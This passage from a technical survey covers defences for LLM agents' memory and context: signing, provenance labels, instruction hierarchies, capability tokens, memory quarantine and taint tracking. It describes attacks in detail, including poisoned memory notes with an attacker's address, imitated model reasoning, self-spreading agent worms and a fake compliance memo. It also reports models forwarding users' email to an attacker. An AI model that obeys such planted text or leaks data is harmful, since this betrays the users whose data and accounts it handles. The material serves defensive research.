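Sharma presents a theorem to show that signing, or some other record of origin, is necessary. According to the theorem, if a deterministic filter looks only at an entry and a question, an attacker with unlimited resources can always find a harmful entry that the filter will admit for the target question. No such filter can therefore guarantee an attack success rate below 100%. The proof assumes that every question has some fluent text with a similar embedding. The attacker adds a false claim to that text, which barely changes the embedding if the text is long enough.

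The theorem is false as stated. A filter that rejects everything, with f(m, q) = 0 for every m and q, is deterministic and uses only content, yet it admits no harmful entries. The proof shows that the attacker's text is fluent and on topic, but this implies that the filter admits the text only if the filter admits all fluent, on-topic text.

A filter that rejects everything makes a memory useless, but some practical filters are also exceptions to the theorem. For example, an assistant that answers from a fixed handbook could admit only exact copies of the handbook's passages. The proof also assumes that the model will repeat any false claim it reads, but in the test where the agent saved the false entries itself, it resisted the claim in 3 of the 15 scenarios even without a defence.

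A narrower claim holds without any assumption about embeddings. A filter that sees only m and q cannot let honest writers add new facts and also block every false one. For example, "The approval limit is now $50,000" is useful if the finance department has just raised the limit, and harmful if an attacker made it up. The filter receives the same m and q in both cases, so f(m, q) is the same, and it must either reject the honest entry or admit the false one. Telling them apart takes information from outside the text, such as who wrote it or what the finance department's own records contain.

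The experiments fit this narrower claim. Attacks still succeeded 87% to 100% of the time against Sharma's filter, which looked for suspicious keywords, odd wording and unusual meaning. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that a filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but blocked none of 360 plainly worded false memories. When such statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, the memory lost two-thirds of its usefulness.

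### When a permitted writer saves the hostile text

*MemLineage* tested signatures on their own against three attacks. In the table, 1 means that the attack succeeded and 0 that it failed.

| System | An outsider plants an entry | Hostile text arrives by a permitted route | The agent summarizes a hostile source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures and log only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
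| Full system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planted entry, modelled on AgentPoison, fails because the outsider's key is not in the registry. In the other two attacks, the agent saves the hostile text under its own registered key, so the signature is genuine. The full system stops these attacks by tracing each entry back to its outside source through a derivation graph.

The middle attack is modelled on MemoryGraft, but the text enters memory by a different route, which decides the result. Srivastava and He's original attack bypassed the agent's normal way of saving, so a signature check could have stopped it. The version in *MemLineage* assumes that the text arrives as a tool result, an upload or another agent's message, and that the agent then saves it normally.

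Each of these ones and zeros comes from a scripted attack with no language model involved, so 1,000 repetitions gave identical results. They show whether each mechanism blocks the route it should block, and do not estimate real-world rates. Live models often ignored the hostile text. In one test with no defence, the agent summarized a hostile vendor document in one session and retrieved the summary in a second. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never did.

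*MemLineage* also reports a live comparison on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack in one case with no defence and in one with signatures only. An agent set up to trust the records in tool results carried it out in all six cases under both conditions. Valid signatures may give other models little protection too. Leong gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, validly signed records containing an instruction to delete files, and they tried to obey in 62% to 100% of trials.

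The backup note belongs in the table's last column. It passes the signature check in both designs, but neither check verifies where the outside address came from.

*MemLineage* has fields for the source and the parent entries. Once the program fills them in, the signature keeps an intruder from erasing the link to the stranger's page. But the program has to record that link when it saves the note, because the signature is just as valid if the program leaves the page out.

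## Can prompts, tools and documents be signed before the agent reads them?

*MemLineage* signs the backup note only after the agent has read the stranger's page and rewritten it. Developers could try to establish authorship earlier by having users sign their requests, tool makers sign their tools and publishers sign their pages. A program can check these signatures before it calls the model, but the model might still treat signed and unsigned text the same way.

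### Who checks the signature?

A language model can't reliably verify a signature. Checking an Ed25519 signature takes exact arithmetic on numbers of about 77 digits, and a model may write that the check succeeded without doing it. An attacker could encourage this by adding a sentence that declares the signature valid. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) assigns the check to a separate program, Shield, which guards against applications that alter a user's question on its way to the model. The user signs the question and Shield verifies the signature. The model then compares the verified question with the application's version to see whether the meaning has changed, so this last step depends on the model's judgment.

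Some early "signatures" were not cryptographic. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaced the word "delete" in the user's requests with a secret nonsense word and set up the model to issue a real deletion command only in response to that word. If a stranger's email asked the agent to delete everything, the model would issue an invalid command. No attack succeeded in small tests on ChatGPT-4 and ChatGLM-6B, although ChatGLM-6B handled only 73% of genuine requests correctly in one group. The secret word works more like a password than a signature because it is the same in every message, whatever the user wants deleted. A hostile email might therefore still change which file the agent deletes.

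In *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a program computes five new HMAC codes for every request and uses them as secret tags, two for the input and three for the output. The model answers every instruction it finds, including the attacker's, but puts its answer to the user under one tag and any other answers under another. Ordinary code then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest. The attack success rate fell to near 0% on GPT-3.5 for several kinds of attack, and to 0% on Llama 3 for attacks optimized by computer. An attacker can't guess the tags, but might still succeed by persuading the model to put its answer to the attacker under the user's tag.

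*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses cryptographic signatures. A program tags each piece of the prompt with its type, source, time and trust rating, then signs the text and tag together. A gateway checks every signature before the prompt goes to the model, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. If all pass, the model receives the text with its trust ratings, along with written instructions never to treat untrusted text as commands.

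Peh tested fencing on restaurant reviews, some of which ended with a fake system instruction to give a rating of 100. Without fencing, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With fencing, none did. The signatures didn't cause this improvement, because none of these attacks forged a tag. The gateway passed on the hostile reviews correctly labelled as untrusted, and the models resisted them because of the labels and written instructions, which would have looked much the same to the models without any cryptography. Peh tested forgery only once, with a review containing a fake trusted tag, and the gateway rejected it.

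Rejecting the whole prompt lets anyone who can post a review block the prompt that contains it. A single program that builds and sends the prompt could neutralize fake tags instead and would not need signatures. Signatures are more useful when the text passes through a database or another company's system after it is labelled. Peh's code also joins the text and its details without a separator, the same mistake Amazon made in its early request-signing method.

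Another option is to check signatures when the model asks to use a tool. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, have the agent sign each instruction that it derives from the user's request. The signed record includes the instruction's parent and the original request, and permissions can only shrink along the chain:

permissions of the new instruction = parent's permissions ∩ tool's policy ∩ organization's policy

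If the user asks for an analysis of sales data and the policy excludes password files, a hostile report can't restore access to those files, however the model interprets it. Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they leave the full evaluation details to a later version.

The signatures in this design also protect less than they seem to, because an agent can validly sign an instruction that it derived from a hostile report, just as it can sign a poisoned note. The list of forbidden resources, rather than the signatures, protects the password files. If the task allows the agent to read the customer list and send email, an instruction to email that customer list to a stranger passes both the signature check and the resource check. An optional model that compares each instruction with the original request might flag it. Rajagopalan and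 Rao acknowledge that their signatures and policies don't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

### Telling the model who wrote what

Peh's trust ratings reach the model as text, and everything else in its context also influences what it does. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured how much difference such labels make. They gave open models of up to 70 billion parameters 450 tasks, each with one correct next action, and added a statement pointing to a different action, such as cancelling an order that the customer wanted to exchange. These statements lowered the models' support for the correct action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when labelled as trusted and by 1.10 when labelled as untrusted, so the warning removed only about half of their influence. Switching the label changed the action in only 5.4% of cases.

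Role markers are harder to forge than written labels. As Penman explains in *Semantic Overlays* (2026), the software that splits text into tokens keeps the special role tokens out of message contents, so a web page can't contain a real one. But models don't always rely on the markers. Penman cites reports of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 confusing the user's turns with their own.

Ye and colleagues exploited this weakness by imitating a model's private reasoning. They hid a command to upload a file of secrets in a web page that an agent had to summarize. Most models followed the command no more than 2% of the time. When the page also contained invented reasoning in the model's own style, the attack succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the same argument in a different style,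 however, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's servers sign each block of Claude's reasoning and check the signature when a developer's program sends the block back. Two of the four vendors in that study offer this kind of signing, which only the provider can verify. The signature stops a program from passing off invented reasoning as genuine. It doesn't help when a web page imitates the model's reasoning, because the page arrives as a tool result and the server has no signature to check.

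Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above any in tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable answers. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Working down from the top rank:

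Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answers remain, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

So the model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule would not stop the backup note, because an instruction to send the customer list somewhere doesn't conflict with a question about backups unless the developer or user has forbidden that. A developer can create a conflict by telling the model to ignore all instructions in tool results and memories.

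Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to obey the higher-ranking message when messages of different ranks conflict. A second model wrote the lower-ranking messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Code then checked whether the answers obeyed the higher rank. After training, GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2% of attempts by people who adapted their attacks to it, up from 63.8%, but roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. The model became slightly less helpful in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

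Four ranks may not be enough for an agent that reads messages from a manager, a colleague and a supplier, as well as its own notes about them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between instructions of many ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% correct, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. The program could use a signature to identify which colleague wrote a message, but current models can't reliably use that much detail.

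Some researchers have instead built the distinction into the embedding that a model gives each token before processing it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, adds a second learned embedding to represent one of four ranks. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and give every pair a quarter turn:

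(a, b) → (−b, a)

The word "send" in a web page then has an embedding at right angles to that of "send" in an instruction. This rotation preserves the distances between the embeddings of words in the page, so the model can still use what it has learned about their meanings. The model needs some further training to learn what the rotation means, but Zverev and colleagues used ordinary examples that contained no attacks.

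Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text. On a harder set, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. ISE made almost no difference on either set, perhaps partly because its signal fades. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data in the early layers of both designs, but it became less accurate in ISE's later layers. All these attacks were fixed and took place in a single exchange, so the results are weak evidence of how well either design would protect an agent during a long task against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

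Penman's overlays are small trained components that mark untrusted text by adjusting the model's internal state at that text's positions, in every layer except the first. They leave the original model unchanged. Like ASIDE's rotation, the mark lies outside the text, so no wording in a web page can remove it. The overlays reduced the success rate of fixed attacks against Qwen3.5-9B from 99.0% to 0.5% on one benchmark and from 12.8% to 0% on AgentDojo. Penman also trained versions of the same model to recognize markers written in the prompt. These versions ignored planted instructions almost as well as the model with overlays, but became worse at carrying out genuine ones.

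Attackers who adapted to the overlay did better. When another model rewrote the attacks to evade it, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% without the overlay. An attacker with the model's weights could search for strings that defeated the mark, which worked in 72% of 50 test cases. Training the overlay against such strings reduced this to 14%. Ye and colleagues cite a similar gap from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect safety scores. Fixed tests like Peh's are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

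Rotations and overlays also require access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a hosted model has to wait for the provider to offer them. They train the model to ignore commands in a document while still using its facts, so they don't protect against a false fact, such as the wrong approval limit for payments.

### Tools and skills

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's maker writes and the agent's software puts in the model's context. A hostile maker can hide instructions in the description. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets separate servers offer tools to an agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* reports that public registries contain tens of thousands of MCP servers and cites attacks that used poisoned descriptions.

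A maker's signature would stop an outsider from altering a tool's description on its way to the agent. But it would not protect against a maker who offers a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it and then changes the description, because the maker can sign the new version too. The agent's program can detect this change by keeping a hash of the approved description, and can ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash changes.

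Signed descriptions for MCP are still at the proposal stage. According to *Clawed and Dangerous*, provenance data in the protocol could in principle be standardized. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a related scheme that signs the model's requests to use tools. Before a tool runs, a program checks the request against a policy, signs it, verifies the signature and logs the request. The signature shows that the request passed the policy check, but a stranger's web page may still have prompted the request.

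A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is further along in supporting signatures. Each agent publishes a card giving its name, address and skills, and since version 0.3 in 2025 the specification has included an optional signature for the card. The signature protects the card against alteration, but the agent reading it still has to decide whether to trust the key, and a signed card can still exaggerate the agent's skills. The signature also doesn't cover the messages the two agents then exchange.

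Developers already use signed records for ordinary software packages. In-toto, which *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) lists among earlier accountability systems, provides signed statements about the steps in building a package. Sigstore issues short-lived certificates linked to an identity, such as a developer's account, and keeps a public log of signatures, so developers don't have to keep a signing key secure for years. The package registries npm and PyPI accept records that use Sigstore. The same methods could cover agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks.

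Such records would expose somebody who replaced a skill after its maker built it. If the maker put a hostile instruction in the skill, though, the record would show that the maker built it that way. This might help a user decide whom to blame, but the agent would already have read the instruction.

Agents themselves rarely sign their requests. *HDP* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only one of 30 deployed agents, ChatGPT Agent, did so. *HDP* proposes a signed record of how a person delegated a task to an agent, but it is incompatible with another protocol that addresses the same problem. A company that receives requests from many agents will probably have to treat most of those requests as unsigned for some time.

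### Documents

C2PA, a standard that Google, OpenAI and Adobe support, attaches to a file a signed record of its origin and edits. Rajagopalan and Rao object that it covers what AI systems produce and not what they read. But one system's output often becomes another's input, and a program could check the C2PA record of an image or PDF before giving the file to an agent.

This is harder with text. The C2PA record covers a particular file, but a browsing agent usually strips out the page's formatting and keeps a few passages, which no longer match the signed hash. The program would have to check the original file first and then keep its own log of where each passage came from. If somebody copies a paragraph into an email, the C2PA record doesn't go with it.

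Most of the web will probably stay unsigned. Publishers have little to gain from signing old pages, and many new pages have no fixed text to sign because the server assembles them for each visitor from articles, advertisements and readers' comments. Nearly all sites use HTTPS, which shows which server sent a page and protects it in transit, but doesn't leave a signature that the agent could store with the text and check later. An agent that refused unsigned pages would be nearly as limited as one under Biba's strict policy.

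Large email providers already sign outgoing messages with a key belonging to the sender's domain, under a standard called DKIM. An attacker with a free account therefore gets a valid signature on every message, including one with hidden instructions for the recipient's agent. If signing became common on the web too, a shop's signature on a product page would also cover a hostile customer review, which the shop published but may never have read.

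Signing is more useful for a small set of documents from authors the developer knows. For instance, a company could sign its backup policy and have the agent's program accept backup addresses only from documents signed with the company's key. Any other page would count as untrusted, signed or not, so it would not matter that most of the web is unsigned.

An agent usually finds such documents through a search index. Peh suggests labelling and signing documents when the program adds them to the index, while their source is still known. As in *MemLineage*, the signature then protects the label from anyone who edits the database. Search indexes normally store documents as short passages, and Peh advises keeping the label on each one. The program has to sign each passage separately, because a signature that covers the whole document fails on any single passage.

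Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of 206 works, also recommends signing each passage's embedding. A scheme of this kind could compute:

signature = Sign_K(passage ‖ embedding ‖ source)

This would prevent the embedding swaps that Sharma's design allows, but it makes the index harder to maintain. If the database rounds or compresses an embedding after signing, its signature check fails. If the company switches to a new embedding model, it has to sign every passage again.

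The signature also protects an embedding only after the program has computed it. If an attacker plants text in a public page, as in one version of the AgentPoison attack, the program computes the correct embedding for the hostile text and signs both the text and the embedding.

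## Who should be allowed to write to an agent's memory?

A signature shows which program approved a note, but someone still has to decide which programs may write notes, in which part of the memory store and for how long. Operating system designers have made the same decision about files for decades, and developers can borrow two of their methods, access lists and capabilities.

### Access lists and capabilities

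An access list is attached to the object it protects. The list for a project's notes might let the developer edit everything, a research agent add entries, and a billing agent only read. When a program tries to write, the memory service identifies the program and looks it up on the list. With capabilities, the service instead checks the token the program presents. Any program with a token for adding to the project's notes may do so.

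A developer can find out who can write to a store by reading its access list, and can withdraw a permission by deleting a line. Doing the same with capabilities requires a record of every token issued and a way to cancel them. *Clawed and Dangerous*, which reviews 50 papers, lists capability revocation among the areas where research on agents is weak. But capabilities are easier to hand over for a single job. An agent can give a helper one token without anyone editing a list, and without lending the helper its own identity and all the permissions attached to it.

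### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the classic argument for capabilities with a story about a compiler. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, let its customers use a compiler that could write debugging output to any file the customer named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to every file there, including the company's billing file. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

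Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, its customer and its own directory, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no token for it, and so can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

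An agent that saves what it reads is a confused deputy too. The stranger behind the backup note could not write to the memory store, but the agent used its own permission to save what the stranger wanted. *Clawed and Dangerous* gives a more drastic example, in which a developer asks an agent to summarize the issues reported on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to send out the developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. The agent runs with all the developer's permissions, so the computer treats each step as an ordinary command.

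Capabilities solve the compiler's problem better than the agent's. The customer had to name a file, and a token could replace the name. A web page can attack without naming anything, by persuading the agent to use a token the agent already holds. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved a general version of this for a small programming language. Capabilities stopped attacks in which the adversary hands the deputy a reference to the target, but not all attacks in which the adversary influences the deputy less directly. Ruling out every such attack took restrictions that made the language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking where each value came from prevented the attacks with fewer restrictions.

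### A token that lasts an hour

Capabilities can still limit the damage that a misled agent does. Suppose an agent is researching suppliers for project 7 between 14:00 and 15:00, and the memory service gives it a token that only allows adding to that project's notes during that hour. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a kind of token that its holder can narrow without going back to the service. The service has a secret key K and computes a chain of HMACs, using each result as the key for the next:

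t₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "store is project 7 notes")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "operation is append")

t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "time is before 15:00")

The agent's program receives the token number, the three conditions and t₃, but not K or the earlier results. The agent now wants a sub-agent to collect prices, which should take a quarter of an hour. Its program adds two conditions:

t₄ = HMAC(t₃, "time is before 14:15")

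t₅ = HMAC(t₄, "section is prices")

The sub-agent's program gets the token number, all five conditions and t₅. When the sub-agent saves a price, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with t₅ and checks every condition. The sub-agent can't remove the 14:15 limit because it would need t₃, which it can't compute from t₅. Adding "time is before 18:00" would not help either, since the earlier limits still apply.

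A condition can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that nobody has revoked the token. Without such a condition, anyone who obtains a token can use it while its other conditions hold. The program should therefore keep tokens out of the model's context, where a hostile page might cause the model to repeat them. Birgisson and colleagues' tokens take so little computation to make that they can expire within seconds, which limits what a thief can do with one.

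These conditions don't test whether a price is correct. If a supplier's page lists a false price, the sub-agent can use a valid token to save it in the prices section before 14:15.

### Dividing the store

Tokens and access lists are only useful if the memory store is divided into separate parts. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a guide for developers using Amazon's cloud, suggests dividing memory by user, session, agent, group or customer organization, and refusing access across these divisions unless the developer has explicitly granted it. In Amazon's memory service, the developer writes a path such as "/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences", and the service fills in the user's identifier when called. A separate policy limits which paths each agent may use, so if an agent builds a path outside those limits, the service refuses the request.

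Dividing memory by user stops attacks like MINJA, which need a shared memory. It also prevents accidents, since work cited in *PerMIT* found that users of a shared memory can contaminate one another's results without any attacker. Dividing it by agent can keep an agent that reads public web pages from writing to the memory of one that makes payments. Dividing it by session would have stopped the backup note completely, but would have left the agent with no long-term memory.

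Agents that cooperate need some shared memory, and AWS accepts this where the developer has planned it, as with a product handbook that every support agent reads. Warning the model that stored text came from another agent is not enough. AAIF reports a test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which this warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

Developers can also separate facts from standing instructions. "The backup runs at 2 a.m." helps an agent answer a question, while "email me a report after every backup" makes it act in later sessions. Developers could let the agent save facts but allow only the user to add instructions. This rule would block the backup note in the form the agent wrote it. But an attacker could rephrase the note as a fact, such as "the company's backup contact is" followed by an outside address. An agent asked to send the backup contact a file might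 then do the same harm.

The files that an agent loads at the start of every session, or on a schedule, need the strictest protection because the model will read any text saved there. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, examined three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withhold while the maintainers work on fixes. They found 31 files and similar stores that the agent could write to and that the program later put into the model's context. Task lists that the agent checks on a schedule were especially dangerous. A single hostile message could add an entry to such a list, and at the next check the agent sent the message to other agents, which also saved it. The attack infected a chain of three agents without further human action, even when the agents ran on different frameworks.

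Zha and Wang would make the files that define an agent's identity and rules read-only while it runs. Only an administrator could change them, for example with a signed update. For task lists, they propose a lease, which is a write permission that ends with the task.

### Holding new memories back

When the agent does need to write, the developer can still control what happens to a new entry. In an append-only store, the agent can add entries but not change or delete old ones. If the user has said never to send the customer list outside the company, that instruction stays in the store even if a web page persuades the agent to try to delete it. The agent might still retrieve a newer, contradictory note and follow that instead. Amazon's service keeps outdated records and marks them invalid, which preserves the history for an investigator. But a genuine instruction goes out of use if the service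 wrongly marks it as outdated.

A quarantine goes further by keeping new entries out of trusted memory until they pass a check. In Zha and Wang's design, summaries, tool results and the agent's own notes all go into a store of candidates, which the program never loads automatically. The program promotes a candidate *c* only if it meets every condition:

promote(*c*) = right format ∧ allowed source ∧ allowed scope ∧ authority ≤ limit ∧ lifetime ≤ limit

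The model may propose a memory, but ordinary code decides whether to promote it. The format might have fields for a preferred language or a project's deadline, but none for free-form instructions, so the code would reject the backup note. Zha and Wang accept that this makes memory less expressive. The design also depends heavily on the source check. If the program had recorded the wrong source, a format with a field for backup addresses would admit the attacker's address.

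Expiry would help against the backup note if the program deleted the note before the user next asked about backups. Expiry suits notes about a task in progress better than notes about a user's allergies, which the agent should remember for years.

A developer can also have the agent ask the user to approve each new memory, showing the exact text and its source. But people tend to stop reading the requests if the agent asks too often.

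### Rules that no agent can override

The owner of a file usually decides who may use it, but under mandatory access control, central rules apply to every program, whatever permissions it has been given. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents with a system called SEAgent. It labels every tool, agent and document database in advance. A tool's labels include how sensitive its action is and whether its results come from a trusted source. While the agents work, SEAgent records which agent passed information to which, and checks this record against its rules before each tool call.

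One demonstration involves a confused deputy. A user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source, and its hidden instructions make it ask the home's smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent is allowed to open the door, so a check of its permissions alone would find nothing wrong. SEAgent blocks the call under this rule:

deny if an unverified agent → any steps → a tool above low sensitivity

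Ji and colleagues tested four rules of this kind on two sets of attacks. On InjecAgent, which they extended with poisoned documents, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 7% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, they succeeded in 39.1%. SEAgent reduced all of these rates to 0%. This follows largely from the design, since the rules block sensitive tools whenever untrusted text could have influenced the call. It also depends on the labels being right, which a language model proposed and people corrected. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids.

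Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other sets of tasks, so they don't show how much of AgentDojo's ordinary work the agent could still finish when they got the 0% result. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then use it to reach the same tools.

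SEAgent's memory avoids the rewriting that hid the source of the backup note. After each exchange, it clears the agent's context and keeps the original requests and tool results in an append-only record, each tagged with its origin. Each agent and each user has a separate record. A separate model selects earlier entries relevant to the user's next request, without rewriting them, and SEAgent restores the links to their sources. A hostile page from an earlier exchange is therefore still labeled untrusted when it returns to the context. With this memory on, the share of correct tool calls on API-Bank fell from 73.0% to 68.3% on average, and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools.

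### Reducing an agent's powers after it reads

Agents often have to read untrusted text to do their jobs, so Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, limits what they can do afterwards. Once the model has read an outsider's email or web page, it may still summarize and classify text and save ordinary files, which the program marks as tainted. It may not send messages, run commands or change trusted memory unless a separate check or a person allows it. It can do these things again once the program clears its context or something other than the model approves the text.

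The same limits apply when the agent opens a tainted file later. The program may show the file to the model only if those powers are switched off. Ordinary code may open it at any time, provided it returns only a result such as "valid" or "not valid". The agent could therefore save its backup note and read it weeks later, but not while it could email the customer list.

Zha and Wang prove that hostile text that has been saved and read again cannot be used for a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the program checks every such reading and action, and that taint marks are never lost. In a test on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They write that ordinary work continued undisturbed, but give no figures for tasks completed. Like the similar rule that Das and colleagues tested, RTW-A interferes with answering an email the agent has just read.

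### Taking away recall

Memory Sandbox is a blunter measure that lets the agent save notes but removes its tool for reading them back. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested it on nine open models using a fake compliance memo that contained an instruction to send a copy of all outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saved this rule, worked through two unrelated sessions and then received a request to draft a status email. Eight of the models sent a copy to the attacker in nearly every run without a defence, but never did so with Memory Sandbox. The ninth, QwQ-32B, resisted the attack without the defence and failed with it, but this result did not recur after a restart.

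Filters on the user's request had no effect because the attack wasn't in the request. Filters on retrieved documents scanned the memo, but their small detectors never flagged it. Warnings in the prompt did not protect any model whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce.

Memory Sandbox fails if the agent can find the hostile instruction somewhere else. In further tests, Mistral Large 3 searched the company's documents, found the memo again and sent the email in 39 of 40 runs. GPT-5.1 did so in 74 of 99 runs, but in none of 285 once Leong removed document search as well. It also never did so in 210 runs where the recall tool remained but returned no results. The GPT-5.1 rates are rough because a bug corrupted the notes the agent saved, but the logs show that every successful attack used document search.

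The larger drawback is that an agent that can't recall what it saved gets little use from its memory. *MemLineage* ran scripted tests on an imitation of Memory Sandbox, which blocked all three attacks but also all four harmless tasks. Leong tried a less strict version that returns the saved note after deleting forwarding instructions and any email address that isn't in the user's current message. This reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on three models. The filter would also remove the outside address from the backup note, though Leong warns that an attacker could disguise an address to get past it.

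### What current products let people control

AWS's guide covers partitions, a separate role for each agent and alarms for an agent that writes unusually often or tries to read another partition. It recommends an HMAC on sensitive records as an extra. A path containing user and session IDs can help a developer trace a bad memory to one conversation. The guide has no step for recording which web page or email in that conversation led to the memory, so the developer would have to add that.

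Consumer assistants leave more to the user. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, users could read the saved entries, delete them or switch the feature off. Google added a page of saved information to Gemini later that year, and Microsoft gave Copilot a memory with user controls in 2025. Anthropic also released a memory tool in 2025, but for developers. Claude sends requests to create, change or delete files, and the developer's program carries them out, so the developer can make some files read-only or hold back new ones.

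ChatGPT's original memory list showed the wording of each memory but not the document or page it came from. A user checking the list could spot an unfamiliar outside address, but a plausible false preference planted by a document would look the same as a real one.

### Attacks that use the agent's own permission

An agent that keeps notes needs permission to write them, and hostile text can work through that permission. Zha and Wang showed this by repeating their attack on one framework with different permissions switched off:

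| Agent's permissions | Does the hostile text stay in memory? | Does it spread to other agents? |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Only the last setting stopped both, but it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. The agent uses the same permission to save a note whether the idea came from the user or a web page.

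The model itself could refuse to save suspicious text, and some models do. In October 2026, Leong ran the compliance-memo attack on 29 hosted models. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing in ten runs, while GPT-5.1 saved the rule and sent the email in all ten. GPT-5.4 saved the rule in all 40 runs where the user asked only for a draft, but never sent the attacker anything. When Leong supplied the content and asked it to send the email, it copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs.

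## How can trust labels follow data through an agent's work?

A trust label can record whether the idea for an action came from the user or from a stranger, but only if the program passes the label on whenever the agent reads, summarizes or acts. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both from 2025, pass labels on in different ways, and many later designs build on these systems or are compared with them.

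### One email taints the rest

A program can't see which parts of the context a model used to write its output. The safe assumption is that the model used all of them, so the output gets the least trusted label in the context:

label of output = label of message 1 ⊔ label of message 2 ⊔ … ⊔ label of message n

Suppose a user asks an agent to check for new email, pay the rent and move a meeting. The context starts out trusted but becomes untrusted when the agent opens an email from a stranger. Every later tool call inherits the untrusted label, so a rule that sensitive actions need a trusted label blocks both the payment and the calendar change, even if the email is a harmless newsletter. When Costa and colleagues enforced rules of this kind on a GPT-4o agent, the share of Slack tasks it finished fell from 93% to 20%.

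*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a similar rule, which gives each tool call the lowest trust level among the data it depends on. The rule is simple and easy to audit, but its results are only as accurate as the labels that data gets on arrival. For example, a mail server can verify a sender's address but not what the sender wrote. If the program puts one label on the whole email, the verified address gets the same low trust level as the text.

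### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, keeps most untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the agent's work. It labels every message, tool call, tool-call argument and field of a tool's result. Each label marks the item as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and lists the people who may read it. When the program combines two items, only people who could read both may read the result.

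After each tool call, the program compares the label of every returned field with the label of the planning model's context. If a field would make the context less trusted, the program stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. The model can use that name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program then substitutes the real text without adding it to the model's context.

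If the task is to summarize the text, a model still has to read it. FIDES uses a second model with no tools, which may be a separate session of the same model. It reads the variables and answers the planner's question, and the program stores the answer in a new variable with the variables' combined label. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern", in which only the model without tools sees untrusted text. FIDES relaxes the pattern by letting the planner open a variable itself, but the planner's context then takes on that variable's label.

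Ordinary code checks each tool call before running it, and stops the call if it breaks a rule. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

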